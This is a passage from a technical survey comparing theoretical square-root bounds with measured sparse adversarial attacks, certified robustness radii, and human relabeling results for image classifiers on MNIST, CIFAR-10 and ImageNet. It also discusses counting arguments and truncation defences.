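Real images don't meet the assumptions of either inevitability theorem closely enough for it to give a useful proven limit. The square-root bound can still be used for comparison, because it gives the number of changes that would be enough if pixels were independent. Researchers have measured how many changes attacks need on real images, how many a certificate can protect against, and how many lead people to label an image differently.

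### The bound for each data set

If a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs and the pixels are independent, McDiarmid's inequality implies that a random input is on average at most 1.52√n pixel changes from a misclassified one, where n is the number of pixels. This is about 42 changes on MNIST, 49 on CIFAR-10 and 340 on ImageNet at 224×224. As a share of the image, the bound falls from 5.4% on MNIST to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet.

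If n counts colour coordinates instead, the bound becomes 84 for CIFAR-10 and 589 for ImageNet, but stays at 42 for MNIST, whose images are greyscale. This version also assumes that the colour channels are independent, which is even less realistic.

Attack studies usually report medians. McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of 2.11√n for half of all inputs, which is 59, 67 and 472 pixels for the three data sets. Comparing attack medians with the bound on the mean therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is.

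### Attacks on standard networks

The one-pixel attack and other early searches showed that changing very few pixels is enough to fool a classifier on some images. Newer attacks look for the fewest pixel changes that fool the classifier on each image, which gives a median number of changes for a whole test set.

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a gradient-based attack. Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of changed coordinates, because that number stays the same until some change becomes exactly zero. The attack instead minimizes a smooth sum while pushing the network towards a wrong answer. A change of size d contributes d²/(d² + 0.001) to this sum, so a change of 0.5 counts as almost 1, while a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. After each step, the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the network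 is wrong and lowers it when the network is right.

The attack changes each colour channel separately, so its results are counts of coordinates. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it changed a median of 5 of the 3,072 coordinates, and changing 24 was enough for 99% of the images. On a standard ImageNet network, the median was also 5, out of 150,528.

For MNIST, Cinà and colleagues tested only two networks, both trained to resist small changes to many pixels. The median numbers of pixels changed were 16 and 9. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) attacked an ordinary MNIST network on the first 100 training images. Its best method changed about 11 pixels on average, and two others changed about 17 and 29.

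These numbers depend heavily on the attack. On the MNIST network where σ-zero needed a median of 16 pixels, an older method called SparseFool needed 469. σ-zero itself needed 22 when it ran for 100 steps instead of 1,000.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. A program divided a limited number of passes through the network among the attacks. For sparse changes, it gave σ-zero 8,500 of the 12,000 passes, so σ-zero was still the main tool in 2026.

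*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts whole pixels and fixes the budget in advance. Its attack maintains a set of changed pixels of the allowed size and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and what colours to give the new ones, but accepts a swap only if it moves the network closer to a wrong answer. When the attack accepted every swap instead, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

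The attack left a standard CIFAR-10 network correct on 6.0% of images when it could change 5 pixels, and on 0.1% when it could change 10. A standard ImageNet network was correct on 17.2% of images at 20 pixels and 3.3% at 50. The median is therefore at most 5 pixels for the CIFAR-10 network and at most 20 for the ImageNet network. These results are consistent with the σ-zero medians, since 5 changed coordinates lie in at most 5 pixels.

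### Attacks on networks trained for robustness

Training against other kinds of perturbation helps somewhat. Cinà and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 networks trained against small changes to many pixels, and the median adversarial perturbation for each changed between 10 and 15 coordinates. The medians were 20 and 32 for two other networks trained against L1 attacks, which limit the total absolute change and tend to alter few coordinates.

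On ImageNet, the medians for five networks trained for robustness ranged from 0 to 23 coordinates. Cinà and colleagues count zero changes for any image the network already mislabels, which explains the zeros. It also explains why one of the robust networks has a median of 3, below the standard network's 5, since it mislabels 37% of unaltered images, compared with 23% for the standard network.

Training directly against sparse attacks requires an attack fast enough to run throughout training. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, built one by splitting the perturbation into a mask, which selects the pixels to change, and a set of new values. The attack uses gradients to update both. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that networks trained against a faster, single-step version of the attack remain weak against stronger attacks.

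*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained against this attack with a budget of 120 pixels, or up to 360 coordinates. When the attack could change 20 pixels, one network was still correct on 34.8% of images and the other on 58.0%. The smallest perturbation the attack could find therefore has a median size of at most 20 pixels for the first network and more than 20 for the second. Adding three attack runs lowered the second network's accuracy only to 56.3%.

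The surviving images may still have adversarial examples within 20 pixels. Results for networks trained against sparse attacks also depend more on the effort spent searching. Scionis and colleagues score a combination of attacks at 100% if it does as well as running every attack in their collection in full. With 4,000 passes, their combination scored 98.3% on a network trained against Euclidean perturbations but only 91.1% on one trained against sparse attacks. With 12,000 passes, the score on the sparse-trained network rose to 98.2%.

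Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained MNIST networks against L1 attacks as a substitute for sparse ones. They then tested the networks with an older sparse attack that could change up to 25 pixels. The most robust network classified 65% of digits correctly under this attack, while an undefended network classified none correctly. A newer attack would probably lower the 65% figure.

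### What certificates guarantee

Pal and colleagues compared certificates by their median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels for which a classifier is provably correct on at least half of the test images. These were the results in 2024:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 pixels | 22 pixels |
| Feature partition aggregation | 12 pixels | not compared |
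| Randomized ablation, tighter analysis | 10 pixels | not compared |
| Randomized ablation, original analysis | 8 pixels | 16 pixels |

Feature partition aggregation, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, divides the pixels into groups. A network classifies the image from each group alone, and the groups vote. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can alter only one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. In a simple majority vote, a class that leads by 25 votes therefore still wins after any 12 pixels change.

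The two rows for randomized ablation concern the same kind of classifier, so the improvement from 8 to 10 came from a better proof. Levine and Feizi derived the original certificate with a counting argument, and Jia and colleagues later derived a tighter one. Both certificates rely on sampling and hold with 95% confidence, while those for Box-NN and feature partition aggregation hold with certainty.

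Box-NN is certified on more digits than the other methods at most budgets, but on fewer when the adversary can change only a few pixels or none. Its median of 13 doesn't reflect this weakness at small budgets, and comes with more mistakes on unaltered digits.

The true robustness of these classifiers may be greater, which only exact verification, such as the procedure by Deng and colleagues, could settle.

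### How many pixels change the label that people give

An attack that changes 5 of 3,072 coordinates almost certainly does not change the true label of a photograph. An attack with a larger budget may change the true label of a small image. Tramèr and colleagues measured this for MNIST. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives an earlier account of the experiment.

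The researchers started with 100 random test digits and tried to turn each into another digit by changing few pixels. A program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match to each digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. It marked the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the grey scale and grouped them into clusters. Often only one cluster mattered, such as a stroke that closes a loop, so the program tried different combinations of clusters and used an image generator to judge which results looked most like real digits. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average.

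Forty people then labelled 100 digits each. Half of the digits were unaltered, and the rest came from the altered sets, which also included images made under a different limit. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label. Sparse changes succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits. The successful alterations changed a median of 25 pixels and a mean of 25.9. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

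The paper's other counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports that 34 digits kept their original label and 18 produced no agreement, which makes 107 with the 55 successes.

The median of 25 covers only the successful alterations, so it is not the number of changes a typical digit needs. It does mean that the label changed for at least 28 of the 100 digits when 25 or fewer pixels were altered. Fewer changes might be enough, because the program tried only a limited range of alterations.

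These altered digits also show that robust classifiers can miss changes that matter. When people's most common answer had changed, an undefended network gave the new answer 80% of the time, while a classifier designed to resist sparse changes gave it only 38% of the time. In the test with an older attack and a budget of 25 pixels, the same defence had kept 45% of digits correct, compared with none for the undefended network. Among networks trained against L1 attacks, those that withstood larger changes agreed with people less often.

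Certificates have the same weakness, because they guarantee only that a classifier's answer stays the same, not that it stays correct. Tramèr and colleagues showed this for changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel. One classifier was provably correct on 87% of test digits under such changes, assuming the original labels still applied. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time.

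### The figures side by side

The table gives medians for attacks, certificates and human labels, except where marked. The first two rows are hypothetical bounds on the mean.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound if pixels were independent, 1% error | 42 pixels | 49 pixels | 340 pixels |
| Bound if all colour coordinates were independent, 1% error | 42 coordinates | 84 coordinates | 589 coordinates |
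| Attacks on standard networks | 11 pixels (mean) | 5 coordinates | 5 coordinates |
| Attacks on networks trained against dense changes | 9 and 16 pixels | 10 to 15 coordinates | 0 to 23 coordinates |
| Attacks on networks trained against L1 attacks | more than 25 pixels for the most robust (older attack) | 20 and 32 coordinates | not tested |
| Attacks on networks trained against sparse attacks | not tested | one at most 20 pixels, one more than 20 | not tested |
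| Certified radius | 8 to 13 pixels | not compared | not compared |
| Changes that altered people's label | 25 pixels (successful cases only) | not tested | not tested |

Attacks on standard networks need far fewer changes than the theorem's upper bounds, which is consistent with the theorem. The bound on changed coordinates is about 4 times the attack result on MNIST, 17 times on CIFAR-10 and 118 times on ImageNet. ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images and the bound is 7 times as large, but the median number of coordinates that attacks need to change is 5 on both.

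Some of these networks have error rates above 1%. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Cinà and colleagues attacked mislabels 5.2% of unaltered images, and their standard ImageNet network mislabels 23.5%. At these error rates, the bounds fall to 67 and 330 coordinates, so the gaps shrink to factors of about 13 and 66.

In the MNIST column, changing at most 9 pixels per digit can make one of the networks that Cinà and colleagues attacked misclassify half of the digits. Box-NN provably classifies half of them correctly even when up to 13 pixels are changed. The data therefore do not make the first network's weakness unavoidable, although Box-NN makes more mistakes on unaltered digits.

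### What would contradict independence

Unlike an attack, a certificate could contradict the bounds. But a certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same within a radius, while the bound in the table concerns wrong answers. If the true label changes within that radius, the unchanged answer is wrong there, and the bound may still hold.

The version of the theorem for changed answers, described earlier, avoids this problem. Suppose the pixels are independent, and a classifier's possible answers split into two groups that each receive half of the inputs. By McDiarmid's inequality, all but a fraction q of inputs can then be moved into the other group by changing at most

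√(n ln 2/2) + √(n ln(2/q)/2)

pixels. The second term uses q/2 instead of q because inputs in either group may be unusually far from the other.

For q = ½, the bound is 1.42√n, or 40 pixels on MNIST, 46 on CIFAR-10 and 319 on ImageNet. If a classifier with balanced answers were certified against 40 changed pixels on more than half of the MNIST digits, the pixels could not be independent. For q = 1%, the MNIST bound is 63 pixels, so certifying such a classifier against 63 changed pixels on just over 1% of the digits would also rule out independence.

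The certified medians of 13 pixels on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image size, are well below 40. The results for the more robust of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks would also be consistent with independent pixels, even if every image that survived at 20 pixels were truly safe, because 20 is less than half of 46. Pixels are not independent, but the robustness figures in the table don't prove it.

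On MNIST, a certificate that covers 40 pixel changes on most digits might not be desirable, because the classifier could easily be ignoring changes that people notice. In the human experiment, at least 28 of the 100 digits took a new label after changes to at most 25 pixels.

### Limits that the table leaves open

The most interesting number for real images would be the smallest budget that defeats every possible classifier on most inputs. The table contains only a lower limit on this number, and only for MNIST. Box-NN is certified on half of the test digits at 13 pixels, so an adversary must change at least 14 pixels to make every classifier fail on more than half of them. Any answer other than the original label counts as a failure here.

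The table gives no upper limit on how robust a classifier can be. The bounds for independent pixels don't apply, because pixels in real images are dependent, and attacks defeat only the networks they target. The human experiment gives no limit either, because a classifier that agreed with people on every altered digit would make no errors under the error-region definition, however many pixels an adversary changed. The attack results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't show whether a much more robust classifier exists.

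## Why classifiers fail at fewer pixels than the bounds allow

Changing at most 5 coordinates makes a standard CIFAR-10 network fail on half of the test images, while the bound for independent coordinates allows the average number of changes needed to be as high as 84. The bound must hold even when the error region is a Hamming ball, the slowest-growing region for fair bits, in which every coordinate counts equally. A classifier that relies on some coordinates more than others can be much easier to fool.

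### Equal and unequal weights

Suppose an input consists of n fair bits, each −1 or +1. A linear classifier multiplies each bit by a weight and adds up the results. It errs when the total is above a threshold that 1% of inputs exceed. A typical input has a total near zero, and the adversary raises it fastest by flipping the −1s that have the largest weights. The number of flips depends on how the weights are spread:

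| Weights | Flips, n = 784 | Flips, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 33 | 1,163 |
| The i-th weight is 1/√i | 7 or 8 | 13 or 14 |
| Ten weights of √n, the rest 1 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, the error region is a Hamming ball about 1.16√n flips from a typical input. In the middle row, the number of flips grows roughly as the logarithm of n. In the last row, the ten heavy bits produce most of the variation in the total. The threshold is about 7.6√n and flipping a heavy bit adds 2√n, so four flips are enough however large n is.

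Harper's theorem gives the same limit for all three classifiers, 1.17√n flips for half of all inputs, but only the first comes close to it. Attacks on image networks exploit the same weakness when they use gradients to find the coordinates that most influence the output, even though these networks are not linear. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not directly push a network to rely evenly on all coordinates.

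### A count based on the number of classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that an adversary can usually give an input any chosen label by changing about m coordinates, where m is the number of classes, regardless of the total number of coordinates, n.

The argument begins with m linear tests, each of which checks whether a weighted sum of the input's n coordinates is positive or negative. With m = 20, the tests can divide the input space into more than a million regions, one for each pattern of signs. To reach a given region, the adversary looks for a few coordinates whose combined effect on the 20 sums has the right signs, then enlarges the change until it outweighs the sums' original values. With random weights, two coordinates usually suffice once n is somewhat above 250. In an experiment at n = 250, pairs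 of coordinates could produce about 35% of the sign patterns, and this share rose quickly as n grew.

Their main argument concerns networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The input space of such a network divides into many regions, and within each region the m class scores are linear functions of the input. Let x be the image under attack and y any image that already has the desired label. The adversary looks for an image that differs from x in only m coordinates but receives exactly the same scores as y:

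1. Draw a straight line from x to y and record the scores along it. They trace a path made of straight pieces.
2. Choose m coordinates of x and freeze all the others. Within the current region, an m×m matrix converts changes in these coordinates into changes in the scores.
3. Invert the matrix to find the change that moves the scores along the recorded path.
4. Continue until the path bends or the image enters a new region, then repeat with the new matrix.

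The search may take thousands of steps, but they all change the same m coordinates, so the Hamming distance never exceeds m. Under Euclidean distance, the steps could add up to a large distance.

The search can get stuck if the step given by the matrix in a new region leads straight back across the boundary. Letting the search change one more coordinate avoids this and raises the count to m + 1. The search might also take infinitely many ever-shorter steps without reaching its goal. Shamir and colleagues could not rule this out and list it as an open question, so their argument is not a complete proof.

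They tested it on an MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.7% accuracy. MNIST has ten classes, so the predicted number of changes is 11. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits by changing only those pixels. In the example they describe in detail, a 7 received the same ten scores as a 3 to two decimal places. Many of the searches failed, and none succeeded with 10 pixels. The demonstration covers a single digit and a small network.

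### Comparing m with √n

The argument of Shamir and colleagues, unlike the square-root bound, needs no assumption about the data and applies to every input, but it covers only networks that meet their conditions. Enlarging an image raises the square-root bound but does not change m + 1.

For MNIST, m + 1 is 11, while the bound for 99% of inputs is 85 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so m + 1 is 1,001, which is much closer to the bound of about 1,180 coordinates for 99% of inputs. Neither count explains why attacks on a standard ImageNet network needed to change a median of only 5 coordinates.

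Part of the difference is that those attacks accepted any wrong answer. To cause one, an adversary only has to raise some wrong class's score above the correct class's, which means controlling one number, the difference between those scores, instead of m. By the same reasoning as before, about two coordinates should be enough, however many classes there are.

### When the counting argument fails

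Both versions of the count allow the adversary to set a coordinate to any real number. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the resulting images may be invalid or easy to detect. Their example is a linear classifier with n inputs between −1 and 1, weights of size at most 1/√n, and a weighted sum of at least 1 for some input. Changing a fixed number of coordinates can bring that sum down to zero only if at least one of them moves by order √n. If all values must stay between −1 and 1, each change lowers the sum by at most 2/√n, so the adversary needs at least √n/2 changes, or 14 when n = 784.

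Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to images, whose grey values have a limited range. They suggest that an adversary could compensate by changing more coordinates by smaller amounts, but do not say how many more.

They also assume that the matrices are invertible, arguing that a random matrix is almost never singular, but a network can have singular matrices by design. Take the earlier two classes of 100-bit strings, in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.1 in one class and 0.9 in the other. A network can limit each coordinate to between 0 and 1 with two ReLU units, then add up the limited values and compare the sum with 50. It has a single output, so by the count, about two changes should be enough. But a typical member of the first class has 10 ones and withstands 40 changes of any size. Once a coordinate has reached 1, raising it further has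 no effect, so the corresponding entry in the matrix is zero and the search cannot continue.

The count therefore applies to networks in which large values keep their influence, and a designer can limit that influence. Shamir and colleagues expect attacks with about m changes to still work after adversarial training, because the network remains piecewise linear. They name median filters as a possible exception because they say such filters are usually discontinuous. But a median is continuous and piecewise linear, and it resists sparse changes because extreme values have little effect on it.

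Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that images lie near a low-dimensional surface and that training quickly pulls the boundary between classes close to it. Training then slowly forms shallow bulges in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. In this account, the boundary stays near every image, so small changes can move an image across it. The account concerns the size of a perturbation more than the number of coordinates it changes.

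### Classifiers that discard extreme values

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied a setting where they could work out nearly the best possible defence. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes. Each coordinate is an average plus Gaussian noise, and its averages in the two classes are equal in size but opposite in sign. A coordinate's signal strength is the size of its average divided by the standard deviation of its noise. They fixed the overall strength so that the best classifier errs on 15.9% of unaltered inputs.

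That classifier is linear. Linear classifiers are often still the best choice when the size of the perturbation is limited, but they fail completely against sparse attacks. Gaussian values have no upper or lower limit, so an adversary can change a single coordinate with a nonzero weight until it outweighs all the others. Delgosha and colleagues give the resulting error as one half, but an adversary who knows the true label can cause an error every time.

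Their replacement, FilTrun, multiplies each coordinate by its weight and, like the classifier described earlier, discards the b highest and b lowest products before adding the rest. Suppose every original product is at most M in absolute value. Changing b coordinates can push at most b products past that limit, and FilTrun discards all of them. Every remaining product is therefore at most M in absolute value, and the final sum differs from the original full sum by at most 8bM.

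If the coordinates are independent within each class and equally informative, M is of order √(ln n/n). The adversary's total effect then approaches zero as n grows, as long as b is well below √(n/ln n), and FilTrun's error approaches 15.9%, the same as without an adversary.

They also describe an attack that erases all information about the class. For each coordinate whose sign favours the true class, the adversary divides the likelihood of its value under the other class by its likelihood under the true class. The adversary keeps the value with probability equal to this ratio and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. The resulting coordinate has the same distribution in both classes. When all coordinates are equally informative, the attack changes an average of 0.80√n of them, or about 22 out of 784. With a somewhat larger budget, the adversary can almost always complete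 the attack, so no classifier can do much better than guessing.

The threshold is therefore near √n, apart from logarithmic factors, as in the more general 2022 result of Delgosha and colleagues. But FilTrun's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 784 coordinates, the 2021 formula gives no guarantee against even one changed coordinate. With a million, it guarantees an error below one half for up to 5 changes, although √n is 1,000.

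Unequal coordinates matter here too. In one example, the first coordinate has a signal strength of n^(−1/3), and all others have a strength of order n^(−1/2). With a million coordinates, the first is about ten times as informative as any other. The guarantee covers budgets only up to about n^(1/3) if FilTrun uses the first coordinate, but up to nearly √n if FilTrun ignores it. Ignoring it causes a negligible loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

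In another example, there is no sharp threshold. The coordinates form groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each group carries the same total squared signal, much like the weights 1/√i in the table above. As the budget grows, the best defence has to ignore more of the informative coordinates. Their general theorem gives a minimum error of about 24% for a budget near n^(1/4), rising to 50% near √n. (The formula they print for this example omits a square root.)

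Delgosha and colleagues, citing Shamir and colleagues, also state that every piecewise linear classifier fails completely against sparse attacks. FilTrun is a counterexample, because it works by sorting and adding, which are piecewise linear operations that a ReLU network can carry out. A linear classifier is the wrong choice because one coordinate can have unlimited influence on its total.

### Truncation in image networks

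Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, applied this idea to neural networks. For MNIST, they replaced each sum in the first layer with a truncated sum that drops the 10 highest and 10 lowest products. For CIFAR-10, they truncated the input to a convolutional network in a similar way, without a theoretical guarantee. They combined truncation with adversarial training and measured the median number of pixels that an attack had to change. In one test, altered values had to stay within the normal range, and in the other they could be up to 100 times as large:

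| Network | Values within the normal range | Values up to 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 13 pixels | 1 pixel |
| MNIST, truncated | 21 pixels | 17 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3 pixels | 2 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 17 pixels | 11 pixels |

The fall from 13 pixels to 1 shows how much the ordinary MNIST network depends on the limited range of grey values. It also fits the prediction that one or two unrestricted changes are enough to cause some wrong answer. The number of pixels also fell from 22 to 1 for an older defence that compares each digit with generated images.

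The middle column is more relevant for real images because a program can limit every value to the normal range before classifying. Truncation with adversarial training still helped in that setting, especially on CIFAR-10.

In another test, which allowed the larger values, the attack could change 8 pixels and query the network 5,000 times. The truncated MNIST network remained correct on 58.8% of digits, while an ordinary network was correct on none, even after adversarial training. With only 300 queries, the truncated network was correct on 85.9%, so a longer search would probably lower its accuracy further. Truncation had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images. The two MNIST networks scored 98.7% and 98.0%, and the two CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.3% and 87.7%.

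### What happens as resolution rises

Besides measuring localization, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks trained on the same images at four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400. They used Euclidean attacks, so their results do not show how many pixels an adversary must change.

They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four types of training or defence, four sizes, and the collections of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures described earlier. For each network, they found the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, along with the total Euclidean distance it implies:

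| Collection | Mean squared change, 64×64 | Mean squared change, 400×400 | Distance, 64×64 | Distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of between 6 and 23, so attacks became easier in the sense that each coordinate needed to change less. The decline was steepest for ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which generator made a picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a classifier relies on weak cues. The total distance still rose in all three collections, because the largest images have 39 times as many coordinates as the smallest.

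Forcing a particular wrong label took a somewhat larger change than forcing an arbitrary one. For VegSeed, the mean squared change was 3.8 times as large at 64×64 and 2.3 times as large at 400×400. The ratio also fell for Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, but it fluctuated for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed becomes negligible as n grows if every label occupies at least a fixed share of the cube and the density of each class stays bounded. Their measurements of localization suggest that real images do not meet the density condition.

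For the same reason, the inevitability theorems cannot explain the overall trend, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the data or the networks cause it.

The earlier block-averaging argument for big MNIST suggests that the decline is not inherent in the data. A classifier of 256×256 images can average each 4×4 block and pass the resulting 64×64 image to a network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier is at least as robust, by that measure, as the small-image network. For VegSeed, it should withstand changes of about 0.00067, while the best network trained directly at 256×256 withstood only 0.000074. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers shrank their images by a slightly different method and their attack may have missed smaller perturbations. The small-image networks also tended to be less accurate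 on unaltered images, perhaps because networks trained at high resolution gain accuracy from fine details that are easy to disturb.

### Networks with random weights

Some architectures are fragile even before training, whatever the data. Daniely and Schacham study ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They show that, for any fixed input x, most such networks change their answer after a move of about ‖x‖/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The output is small compared with ‖x‖ but the gradient is not, so following the gradient for a short distance changes the output's sign and produces an adversarial example. The theorem covers only networks of this kind, so robust classifiers may still exist for the same data.

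*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends this to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations instead of one for inputs. Rotating the input has the same effect on the distribution of outputs as drawing new random weights. If every unit's response is symmetric about zero, at least half of the rotations give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less. Each of these sets expands quickly, so a small rotation of almost any input can change the sign of the output. A separate theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

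The relevant dimension in this result is the number of values at each position of the input, which is only three for a colour photograph. The guaranteed distance is then longer than the input, so the theorem gives no useful limit for ordinary images. For a fully connected network, which treats the whole input as one position, the distance that suffices with 99% probability is about 47% of the input's length at 784 coordinates and 1.3% at a million. Like the resolution experiments, these theorems measure Euclidean distance, and they do not bound the number of coordinates an adversary must change.
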